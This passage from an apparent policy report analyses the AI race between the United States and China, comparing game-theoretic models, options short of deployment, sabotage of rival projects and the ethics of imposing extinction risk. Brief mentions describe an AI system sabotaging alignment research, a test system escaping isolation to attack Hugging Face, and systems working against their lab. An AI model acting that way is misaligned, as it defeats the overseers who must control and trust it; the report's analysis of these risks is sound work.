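Tan considers the last stage of a race, when two states each have a system ready to deploy. The first to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability π the system is safe and the state gains its full value, V. Otherwise there is a disaster, which costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the two positions are worth:

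Going first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Going second = −(1 − π)D

The disaster term cancels, so going first is better whenever V is above I/π, which Tan calls the preemption threshold. But deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above the survival threshold, [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though the expected value is negative.

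Suppose the risk is 5%, I is 1 and D is 100. The preemption threshold is then about 1.05 and the survival threshold about 6.3. A system worth 3 falls between them. Deploying it has an expected value of −3.15, but letting the rival deploy an equally risky system has an expected value of −5. If D rises to 1,000, the survival threshold rises to about 54 and the preemption threshold stays the same. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of system values at which states deploy at an expected loss.

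Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides not to launch a nuclear first strike normally survives, so the worse a war would be, the less attractive the strike is. In the AI race, a state that holds back can still be destroyed in a disaster caused by the other side.

The result depends on the assumption that somebody is about to deploy. Each state compares going first with going second, but if neither deploys, both get 0, which is better than either −3.15 or −5. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so the rival will accelerate by default. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, starts earlier, when both players can still choose whether to race. Tan reports that cooperation becomes stable in that study's model once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage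 of going first. The disagreement is mostly about whether both sides can still stop. A lab whose rival needs another year is closer to the situation in the RAND study than to Tan's.

Things get worse in Tan's model if each side thinks its own system is safer, because the state then has an extra reason to deploy first. This "saviour premium" equals D multiplied by the difference in safety. Suppose a lab puts its own risk at 5% and the rival's at 10%, with the other inputs as before. The premium is 5 and the cost of deploying is only 1, so the lab would deploy even a system with no value to stop the rival from deploying. The rival may believe the reverse and be equally eager, though they can't both be right. Tan concludes that a smaller AI accident, which many people hope would frighten governments into cooperating, could speed up the race by raising D and therefore the premium. That seems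 too pessimistic if the accident also makes each side doubt its own system, since the premium disappears when neither side thinks its own system is safer.

The preemption threshold also rises if the loser gets a share S of the value, to I/[(1 − 2S)π]. With the original inputs, the loser's share would have to reach about 45% before states waited as long as someone who counted both states' losses would want. In Tan's account, better monitoring helps only for part of the race. A leading state that can see its rival is far behind can risk slowing down, but a state that sees its rival about to finish has a reason to rush out an unsafe system.

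### When the front-runner does better to pause

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that a cautious state still has some chance of winning. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes full precautions, which slow it somewhat but ensure that it causes no disaster if it wins. A state that races accepts a risk of disaster, which is 15% in the main analysis. C is again the harm from a disaster relative to a safe win, and W is the winner's advantage.

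Two other quantities determine who wins. The capability gap, Δ, measures how far the front-runner is ahead of the other state, the laggard. Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how much luck is involved. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner's odds of winning are exp(Δ/σ) to 1. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds by exp(x/σ), where x is the risk it accepts.

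Take a racing risk of 5% in place of their 15%, with W at 1, σ at 0.1 and the front-runner ahead by 0.2 (all illustrative). If both states race, the front-runner wins 88% of the time and the chance of disaster is 5%. If the front-runner pauses while the laggard races, the front-runner still wins 82% of the time and the chance of disaster falls to 0.9%, because only the laggard's victories are risky. For most values of C, giving up six percentage points is well worth it. The front-runner should pause against a racing laggard when C is above:

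[(1 − x)W/x] × [exp(x/σ) − 1] × (its chance of losing if both race) − 1

With these inputs, the threshold is about 0.5. Comparing the thresholds for both states gives four possible situations, or "worlds" as Roussel and colleagues call them:

| | States level (Δ = 0) | Front-runner ahead (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | C below 2.9 | C below 0.5 |
| Trust: both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | C from 2.9 to 5.2 | Never |
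| Subversion: only the front-runner pauses | Never | C from 0.5 to 5.9 |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | C above 5.2 | C above 5.9 |

At the 15% risk Roussel and colleagues use, only the front-runner pauses when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The laggard races because it has little to lose and the front-runner has slowed down out of caution.

The earlier values of L correspond to a C of 4 in case A and 19 in case B. In case B, both states pause whether or not they are level. In case A, a front-runner should pause alone, although the lab should deploy under the break-even model. The results differ because racing in this section's model cuts the laggard's chance of winning only from 18% to 12%, while deploying in the break-even model cuts the rival's chance from 50% to about 10%.

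A cautious front-runner keeps its 82% chance only because pausing barely slows it. If a pause meant certain defeat by a racing rival, the risk of disaster would be 5% whether the front-runner paused or raced. C would then cancel, and racing would be better however terrible a disaster was, as in Tan's result. Which model applies therefore depends on how much of the lead a pause would use up. A lab that is a year ahead can run two months of tests and keep most of its lead, but a lab that is two months ahead and needs a year of tests would lose its lead by pausing.

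The size of the prize, W, matters here too. When the states are level, both pause if C is above 5.2, and halving W lowers that threshold to about 2.1. Roussel and colleagues note that this fits the findings of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, whose *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) also models races for risky technologies. They cite the same works for the idea that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level.

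Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly believe C is high, which would make a joint pause more likely. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and the government safety institutes that followed. This is fairly weak evidence about what a president would do in a close race. Rendall and colleagues quote a more recent statement by President Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is at least as strong evidence for a high W as the summit is for a high C.

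### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. A race makes sense only if the winner would gain a decisive capability, and if states understand this and act to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and describe three dangers that follow.

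The most immediate danger is war. A rival that understood the importance of superintelligence would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centers before the system was finished. If the rival didn't understand this, the state could avoid an attack, but it would also have little reason to race. The state could try to work in secret, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a project of that size. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but only if the race were so close that nobody had time for safety. Theft of the system would erase the state's lead, and preventing theft would give the rival more reason to attack.

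A state that got past this danger could still lose control of its system. AI capabilities would probably have to improve extremely fast to overwhelm a nuclear power before it could respond, which would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling them. Losing control of a system able to defeat every army on earth would also be especially dangerous.

If a state is racing to save its democracy from a foreign dictatorship, even an AI system that stays under human control could destroy that democracy. The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive capability over their own country too, which would make a coup much easier.

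Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Racers usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take a position in between. They start with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, then lower the value of a joint race, because of its risks, and the value of racing alone, because the winner may not gain a decisive capability.

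| Payoff to a state | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into anything except their order. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even poor monitoring could support an agreement. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's, racing is never worse than holding back if the rival's choice is fixed, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. The main disagreement is about how good it would be to win alone (the second column), which depends on whether one expects a lone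 victory to bring war, loss of control or a coup, or to be safe and under a democratic government.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to doubt that the leader in a race would gain a decisive advantage. If AI improves in many small steps, being one step ahead may achieve little, and a decisive capability might require a lead of fifteen steps. Rivals can steal models or sabotage data centers long before the lead gets that large. Racing also makes safety research less useful. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability, and a test that finds a dangerous fault doesn't help a lab that can't stop without losing the race. Some of the necessary work, such as passing laws or negotiating with a rival, can't go much faster however good the AI is.

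Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case also depends heavily on the claim that one side's choice affects the other's. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the state does. With their payoffs, racing then gives the state 1, while holding back gives it 3 multiplied by the chance that the rival also holds back, so holding back is better if that chance is above one in three. But they take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless, because they consider that unrealistic. A lab that wants to deploy will probably say it is in that situation.

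The self-defeat argument also has some tension over how rational the states are. Katzke and Futerman's case requires a rival alert enough to attack over a threat that doesn't exist yet. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but would also lead them to neglect the danger of losing control. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a race could raise the risk of a conflict over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. The self-defeat argument doesn't require all three dangers to be large, because even if war is unlikely and a state is confident of controlling its system, the danger of a coup at home remains.

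### The racers' reply

The racers' main reply is that restraint by one side doesn't bind the other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American race in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else, as Katzke and Futerman quote him, and he thinks China could still win. Advocates of this view want a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence first and use the advantage to protect itself. They think relying on an agreement with Beijing may be dangerously naive. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended building AGI through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

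The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, raised a similar objection to the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive had announced a roadmap toward superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. Roussel and colleagues report that the institute argued a one-sided ban would therefore "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Even if a joint race would be disastrous, a state in a trust dilemma should still race if it is confident that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a self-interested United States would build superintelligence. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it regards Chinese dominance as equal to a disaster. It goes ahead because 10% is less than 20%. This result depends on how bad Chinese dominance would be. In case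 A, the expected loss from a rival victory is only 0.36 of the loss from a disaster, so a 20% chance of a rival victory is as bad as about a 7% chance of disaster, and the United States should wait.

Racers can also argue that a large lead makes everyone safer, because the leader can use some of it to take precautions. Armstrong and colleagues' formula for complete information gives this some support, since the best team's safety level rises with its advantage. But the teams in their model have fixed capabilities that racing can't increase. A real lab may have to skimp on safety to build the lead, then use up the lead doing the safety work it skipped. A large lead would also give a rival the strongest reason to steal the system or attack the project.

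The weight of the racers' reply depends on whether the rival would keep going if the other side slowed down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was no real race to AGI yet, because governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think China still doesn't appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American effort to beat China could cause China to start racing. Alibaba's announcement doesn't settle whether China is racing, because a company's investment plan isn't a decision by the Chinese state. However, a company could build a dangerous system without such a decision.

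Even if racing is the right national strategy, a lab may still be wrong to deploy a particular system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as trying to develop AGI faster than others. A country could build chips, train models and protect its lead as fast as possible, and still refuse to deploy a system that its own engineers think has a 5% chance of disaster.

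## Options other than full deployment or waiting

A rival's progress can make waiting dangerous without making deployment the best response. In illustrative case A, a lab with a 5% risk of disaster has an expected loss of about 0.185 if it waits and 0.084 if it deploys. Deploying looks much better, but the model so far includes only those two choices.

Suppose another option has its own chance of causing a disaster, a, and leaves the rival with a chance p of getting there first. If neither happens, the lab later deploys its safer version. The expected loss from this option is:

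a + (1 − a)[pH + (1 − p)d′]

In case A, an option that can't cause a disaster (a = 0) beats deploying if it cuts the rival's chance from 50% to about 21%. Deploying would cut it further, to about 10%, but the extra protection isn't worth a 5% chance of disaster. A lab that wants to deploy therefore has to show that no safer option would achieve most of that reduction.

### Using the system for a few tasks

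A lab could use its system only for defense or safety research. The system might search widely used software for flaws, so that engineers can fix them before the rival's system finds them. It might also run on computers with no internet connection and design experiments on how to control systems like itself, while people check the results. This is still deployment, but the system has fewer ways to cause a disaster. In case A, full deployment prevents 80% of the rival's possible victories. If narrow use carries a 1% risk of disaster, it is better than full deployment as long as it prevents at least about 63% of them.

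Labs already limit who can use their most dangerous models. In 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Limiting access helps prevent misuse by outsiders, but it does much less about a system that might itself be working against the lab, because the lab's own engineers can still use it.

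Most of the delay comes from checking the work. Engineers can confirm a software flaw by reproducing it, but a mistake in alignment research may stay hidden until a more capable system depends on it. Agent-4's apparent sabotage in *AI 2027* is an example. Narrow use is therefore better suited to fixing software than to designing the system's successor, though a lab in a hurry may want the successor more. Isolation can also fail, as it did in the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A list of unpatched flaws can also be used for attacks if somebody steals it or a government keeps it for its own use.

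### Letting the government decide

The lab could give the decision to its government, and perhaps the system too. Officials may know from intelligence how close the rival is, and they can negotiate, impose sanctions or prepare defenses. They also have less incentive than the lab to believe that its system is the safe one.

The US government moved toward this role in 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a discussion of how Beijing might react to a model like Mythos, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball describing a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime for frontier models". Trump also took another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, offline. In the same discussion, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at Carnegie, says the administration stumbled through its response from April through July. If a government needed three months to work out its procedures, OpenBrain's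 two-month lead would be gone before the government had examined the system. China also had delays in 2023, when companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules and worked through the first approvals. Sheehan thinks the resulting system could now help Beijing handle a dangerous model fairly smoothly.

Handing the system to the government changes who decides whether to deploy it, but doesn't make it safer. Officials may accept a higher risk if they mainly consider their own citizens, and they could use the system against people in their own country. A state takeover could also alarm the rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that China would act against a US government project to build superintelligence rather than wait to take orders from the winner. A lab could avoid some of these problems by giving the government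 its evidence and the decision, while keeping the system switched off.

### Hardening targets

If the rival seems likely to gain a powerful cyberweapon, its potential victims can patch software, disconnect the controls of power plants and nuclear forces from outside networks, and practice working without computers. An otherwise decisive attack might then be only very damaging.

The side that is ahead has the advantage of seeing in its own systems what the rival's will soon be able to do. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* predicts that any worrying capability in the best American AI will appear in Chinese AI about six months later. ChinaTalk reports that a co-founder of Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has predicted a Chinese model on a par with Mythos by the end of 2026, and that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expects one in February 2027. The later date would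 give defenders about ten months from April 2026, when Washington began to respond to Mythos. A large software company can fix a great deal in that time, but a rural hospital with old equipment and no security staff probably can't.

Hardening also works only against attacks that someone has anticipated. Some defenses can make war more likely, because a state that can block retaliation may be tempted to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses in 1972 partly for this reason, and Hendrycks and colleagues see a lesson in it for AI.

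A more basic limitation is that hardening mostly protects against domination, and the rival's system might instead escape its makers' control. So in case A, a lab with a 5% risk would still do better to deploy, even if hardening cut the loss from domination to zero. In case B, the lab was already better off waiting, and hardening makes waiting even better.

### An agreement before either side deploys

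An agreement with the rival could make its system safer as well as delay it. The two governments might promise not to deploy a system until it had passed tests that both accepted. They would probably also need rules about how such systems are used, such as a ban on attacking nuclear command systems, because a state has good reason to fear a rival's AI even if that AI works perfectly.

The agreement wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose that in case A it cut the rival's chance of reaching a decisive capability first from 50% to 30%, and the chance of disaster from the rival's system from 20% to 5%. The expected loss would be about 0.079, slightly less than from deploying.

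Each side would need ways to check on the other. Inspectors could count AI chips, measure the electricity that data centers use and interview staff, and each government could give notice of large training runs. Chips with built-in verification devices, like those Aarne and Petrie study, could reveal less about a country's research than an inspector would. The two governments could also hold separate keys, so that an operator would need both to start a system. An international agency might run the checks and pass safety methods to both sides, though it would have to be careful, because research on controlling a powerful system can also help people build one. Without legal powers, the agency would depend on governments trusting its expertise.

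Negotiating a treaty with the rival state takes time that the lab may not have. Negotiators took about 20 months to get from an interim deal on Iran's nuclear program to the final one in 2015, and the United States withdrew three years later. A short mutual pause at known data centers would be easier to arrange than a full treaty, and could give negotiators time to work on one.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would last. Armed forces want many of the capabilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This objection is strong against an agreement without verification, but weaker against one with inspections, which they recommend for telling dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a project's code and report whether it complies, without revealing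 anything else.

The United States and China are a long way from such an agreement. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month the two leaders met in Washington and agreed on further talks, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

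They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make companies report incidents at home, then agree which ones to share. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

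After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that neither government put this in a written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even if both sides keep to the agreement, it would allow a company to use a dangerous system for its own research.

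A stricter deal would need more political will than either side has shown. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports Trump saying that he and Xi both want regulations, but he has also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy, argues that Beijing takes the dangers seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Relations have also soured since Shenzhen. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that Beijing called new US limits on Chinese companies' access to chips abroad "economic coercion", and that the two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in December. A lab deciding now could not count on an agreement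 within a few months, though its government could still ask for a short pause.

### Threatening or sabotaging the rival's project

Governments can also try to slow a rival without its consent, most mildly by limiting chip exports. On November 19, 2026, the US Commerce Department extended its controls to some overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu's next major model was already late, and the new rule could push it into 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer, said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. These controls slow future training, so they do little about a system the rival has almost finished.

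Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers will go much further and sabotage a lone bid for superintelligence before it is complete. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect other states to see such a bid as a threat to their survival, whether or not its makers keep control of the system. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and model it on the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Governments that expect sabotage have little to gain from making such a bid.

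The sabotage could start quietly, with spies who learn how a project works and then might use insiders to corrupt its training data or hackers to make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, a government could openly attack the cooling or power systems of data centers and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centers themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by building underground, which would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders could still sabotage the project, or a rival could attack it before construction finished.

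If sabotage can stop a rival's AI project, deploying isn't the only way to stop the rival, and it may not work for long, because the rival could sabotage the lab too. The lab shouldn't attempt sabotage itself, since a company that attacked a foreign government's computers would be committing a crime and might start a war. It would have to persuade its own government to act, which would involve the same delays as handing the government the decision about deployment.

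There are several reasons to doubt that MAIM would work in time:

- A threat is most useful while the rival is still training its system. After that, the rival can copy the finished system to other sites, so destroying a data center may only reduce how many copies it can run.
- Secret sabotage is easy to mistake for bad luck, because training runs often go wrong without any help. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage, but a rival that doesn't know it has been attacked has no reason to stop. Open attacks send a clearer message and are more likely to bring retaliation.
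- Sabotage may cause only a delay. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium.
- The rival may not believe the threat, given the doubts that Rendall and colleagues raise about preventive war.

A small risk of war can also cancel the benefit. Suppose sabotage would cut the rival's chance in case A from 50% to 20%, giving an expected loss of 0.08 if nothing else went wrong. If it might also start a war 30% as bad as extinction, a chance of war above about 2% would make sabotage worse than deploying. (Deploying could start a war too, so a fair comparison would need to include that risk on both sides.)

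MAIM is still an important challenge to the argument for deployment. A government that believes the rival's system would destroy its independence, yet rules out trying to disrupt that system, should be able to explain why a 5% chance of disaster is more acceptable than the chance of war.

### What waiting costs

All these options take time, as does making the lab's own system safer. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them.

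In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer. If no lead is large enough, a lab can cite competition with China to justify deploying every system it builds.

The worry also assumes that China would keep going at the same speed. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, challenged this in an analysis published in December 2026. It puts Chinese labs about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. The larger figure starts from computing power. The leading US labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, which the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese labs recover about half of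 that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides distillation, they can copy methods that US labs have already shown to work, buy training data after the price has fallen, or steal secrets. If US labs slow down, Chinese labs lose some of these advantages and slow down too.

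The effect of a slowdown on the US lead depends on what the US labs hold back. They could keep developing new models at full speed but wait longer before releasing them. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to learn from models six months older, so the actual gap in capabilities might stay the same or grow. This effect should end after six or seven months, because by then Chinese labs would be progressing about as slowly as they would on their own.

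Alternatively, US labs could limit what goes into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to do AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it, because each further improvement takes several times more computing power than the last. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, each accounts for a little over three months of the 13-month lead. US labs would lose about three months of their lead if they gave up half their computing power, and about six and a half if they gave up three-quarters. Limits on AI-driven research are harder to assess. A rival that kept using AI to improve its own AI might progress faster each month, and an estimate based on computing power alone would not include this effect.

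Only some of this reassurance applies to the lab in this report. A lab that delays a public release can still deploy the system internally to write code and design its successor, so the delay wouldn't remove the risk its staff are worried about. If it also stopped using the system internally, it would lose the system's help with research, and its position would therefore be closer to that of a lab under input limits.

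US labs are also making their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk notes that US labs can hide a model's reasoning more easily than the code it writes, so Chinese labs can still learn from the code. If the safeguards work, Chinese labs should fall further behind even without a slowdown, but delaying releases will then have less effect on them.

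The argument is weakest for a secret state project that copies little from US labs' models, because holding back a release wouldn't slow it down. But if the project had no more computing power than today's Chinese labs, it would start 13 to 14 months behind, so the American lab could stop for six months and still be ahead.

A government could close much of that gap by pooling resources. Combining the computing power of four equally large labs would give the project two doublings, worth about six and a half months by the same rough arithmetic. The project would then be about as far behind American labs as Chinese labs are now, and a six-month wait could use up nearly all of the American lead. Limits on renting chips abroad might not hurt the project much if it relied on Chinese chips and stockpiled American ones. Triolo told VOA that China still struggles to supply enough computing power for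 training, and that 2027 would be a critical test of whether its own chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

A rival state with good spies might also steal a system that the lab has never released, in which case better security would protect the lab's lead more than early deployment would. If the rival neither steals nor copies, anyone who claims that it is close to a decisive capability needs to explain where it got the computing power.

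## Whether a lab may impose the risk on others

Even if deploying has the lowest expected loss, the lab may not be entitled to choose it. A surgeon can be right that an operation is a patient's best chance and still need the patient's permission. The objection to deployment is as follows:

1. Deploying exposes everyone on earth to a serious chance of death, and almost none of them have agreed to it.
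2. Most of them live outside the lab's country, so they can't vote out the government that oversees it.
3. They can't escape the risk, and nobody could compensate them after a disaster.
4. The lab gains from deploying in ways that they don't.
5. Under these conditions, nobody may impose a grave risk without authority from the people at risk or from an institution that can speak for them.

Therefore, the lab may not deploy on its own judgment.

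The first two premises are hard to dispute, since about 96% of people live outside the United States. The third is true of a disaster that kills everyone, though a lab could in theory pay people in advance. As for the fourth, the lab's staff would die in the disaster too, but they would also get the money and prestige if the deployment went well. Surgeons get paid too, so the gain isn't wrong in itself, but it makes the lab a poor judge of its own case. The industry's leaders also know about the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10–25% in interviews and kept building. Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise.

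### The taxi driver's offer

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines riding in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver: nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of disaster from a new model, far more is at stake, and the driver asked the passengers, while Altman did not ask the people he would put at risk.

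The comparison works fairly well for an ordinary product launch. Higher stakes don't clearly favor restraint, because the possible benefits are larger too. Häggström himself says that five minutes are insignificant next to the good GPT-5 might do.

A rival changes the comparison much more. Suppose a flood is coming up the road behind the taxi and has a 10% chance of drowning everyone if the car stays where it is. Jumping is now the safer choice, and a driver with no time to ask the passengers could reasonably do it. But if the passengers can't see any water, and the driver earns a bonus for arriving early, they should want to know how he learned about the flood. Häggström does not cover this argument in his essay, except to say that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. That is some reassurance that a rival would not be careless, but very little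 about what would happen if the rival succeeded.

Some people would willingly accept part of the risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wouldn't halt AI development over a chance of extinction below 2%, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter", because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against treating such a limit as an allowance for each new model, because repeated risks add up and every company could claim the same allowance. Aaronson's willingness to accept a risk also doesn't give a lab permission to impose it on people who would set a lower limit.

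### One 7% risk under three accounts

Philosophers disagree about what makes a risk permissible, and a hypothetical case shows where their accounts differ. A lab's system has a 7% chance of causing extinction if deployed now, which waiting would cut to 1%. If the lab waits, the rival has a 50% chance of reaching a decisive capability first, and deploying now would cut that to 25%. The rival's system has a 20% chance of causing extinction. As in the earlier example of the alliance, rival domination would be 30% as bad as death for each of the alliance's 1 billion people and 3% as bad for each of the 7.2 billion people outside it.

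| | Lab waits | Lab deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 10.5% | about 11.7% |
| Chance of rival domination | 40% | about 19% |
| Expected loss to each alliance member (death = 1) | 0.225 | about 0.172 |
| Expected loss to each outsider (death = 1) | 0.117 | about 0.122 |

Deploying helps the alliance and slightly harms everyone else.

An **expected value** calculation adds these effects together. The alliance's gain is equivalent to saving about 53 million lives and the outsiders' loss to about 37 million deaths, so on this view the lab should deploy, even though 88% of the world is worse off. Its merit is that it counts every life equally, including those a rival's system might end. But it lets a benefit to one group justify endangering another that never agreed to the exchange.

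Arguments from **rights and consent** start with the person in danger. The philosopher Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) lists common technical meanings of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and its statistical expectation value. Neither definition covers who created the danger or who agreed to it. In other work, Hansson objects that weighing total risks against total benefits disregards individual people, and he argues that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk. An absolute right would forbid nearly everything, so he allows exceptions when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving is a plausible example, because drivers endanger one another but all get to travel.

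The lab fails this test, since deploying leaves each outsider slightly worse off. Paying them beforehand might make up for that. If we value a life at $1 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the lab would owe each outsider about $5,000, or roughly $37 trillion in total. Even then, it would be odd to call the system equitable, because one company would decide and everyone else could only accept the money.

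Informed consent, as practiced in medicine, doesn't work at this scale. Häggström cites Hansson's dilemma: if everyone has a veto, almost no large project can go ahead, and if they don't, people can't opt out, so it isn't informed consent. Häggström thinks AI companies still need collective democratic consent, from elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but no such election has taken place.

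Under T. M. Scanlon's **contractualism**, an act is permissible only if no one could reasonably reject the principle behind it. In the theory's usual form, we compare individual complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. If we judge people's prospects before the outcome is known, an alliance member's complaint against waiting is about 0.053, and an outsider's complaint against deploying is about 0.005. Because the alliance member's complaint is larger, the lab may deploy. It could do so even with 20 billion outsiders, although waiting would have the higher expected value once there were more than about 10.4 billion. This result is uncomfortable for a theory that many people value for protecting individuals.

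Other contractualists judge complaints by what actually happens to people. If the lab's system kills everyone, the victims' complaint is no weaker because the bet looked good beforehand. But victims of a disaster caused by the rival's system would lose just as much. If we ignore probabilities, the two complaints are equally strong, and we would also have to ban air travel because some plane will eventually crash. A more workable version gives priority to making the worst outcome less likely. On that version the lab should wait, because deploying raises the chance of extinction by a little over one percentage point.

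These disagreements depend heavily on how well deployment would stop the rival. If it cut the rival's chance by 80% instead of 50%, the overall chance of extinction would fall to about 8.9% and outsiders would benefit too. Expected value and both versions of contractualism would then favor deploying, and deploying would also meet Hansson's requirement that the risk work to each person's advantage. The remaining objections would be about fairness and consent. A lab can therefore make its moral case look much stronger by estimating this reduction optimistically.

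### Waiting and nuclear deterrence

The best reply to the consent objection is that waiting imposes risks too. If the lab does nothing in the 7% case, people face a 10.5% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of domination by the rival, and they never agreed to those risks either. A rule that counts only the dangers a lab creates could require the lab to allow a much greater one.

Still, most people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and deploying would raise the chance of extinction from the lab's own system from 0.5% to 7%. The rival's developers would be mainly responsible for a disaster caused by their system. This distinction matters less as the danger from the rival grows, and few people would insist on it if deploying cut the overall chance of extinction from 50% to 7%. It matters much more when deploying barely changes the overall risk, or when the lab could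 reduce the danger more safely, such as by helping to patch the rival's likely targets.

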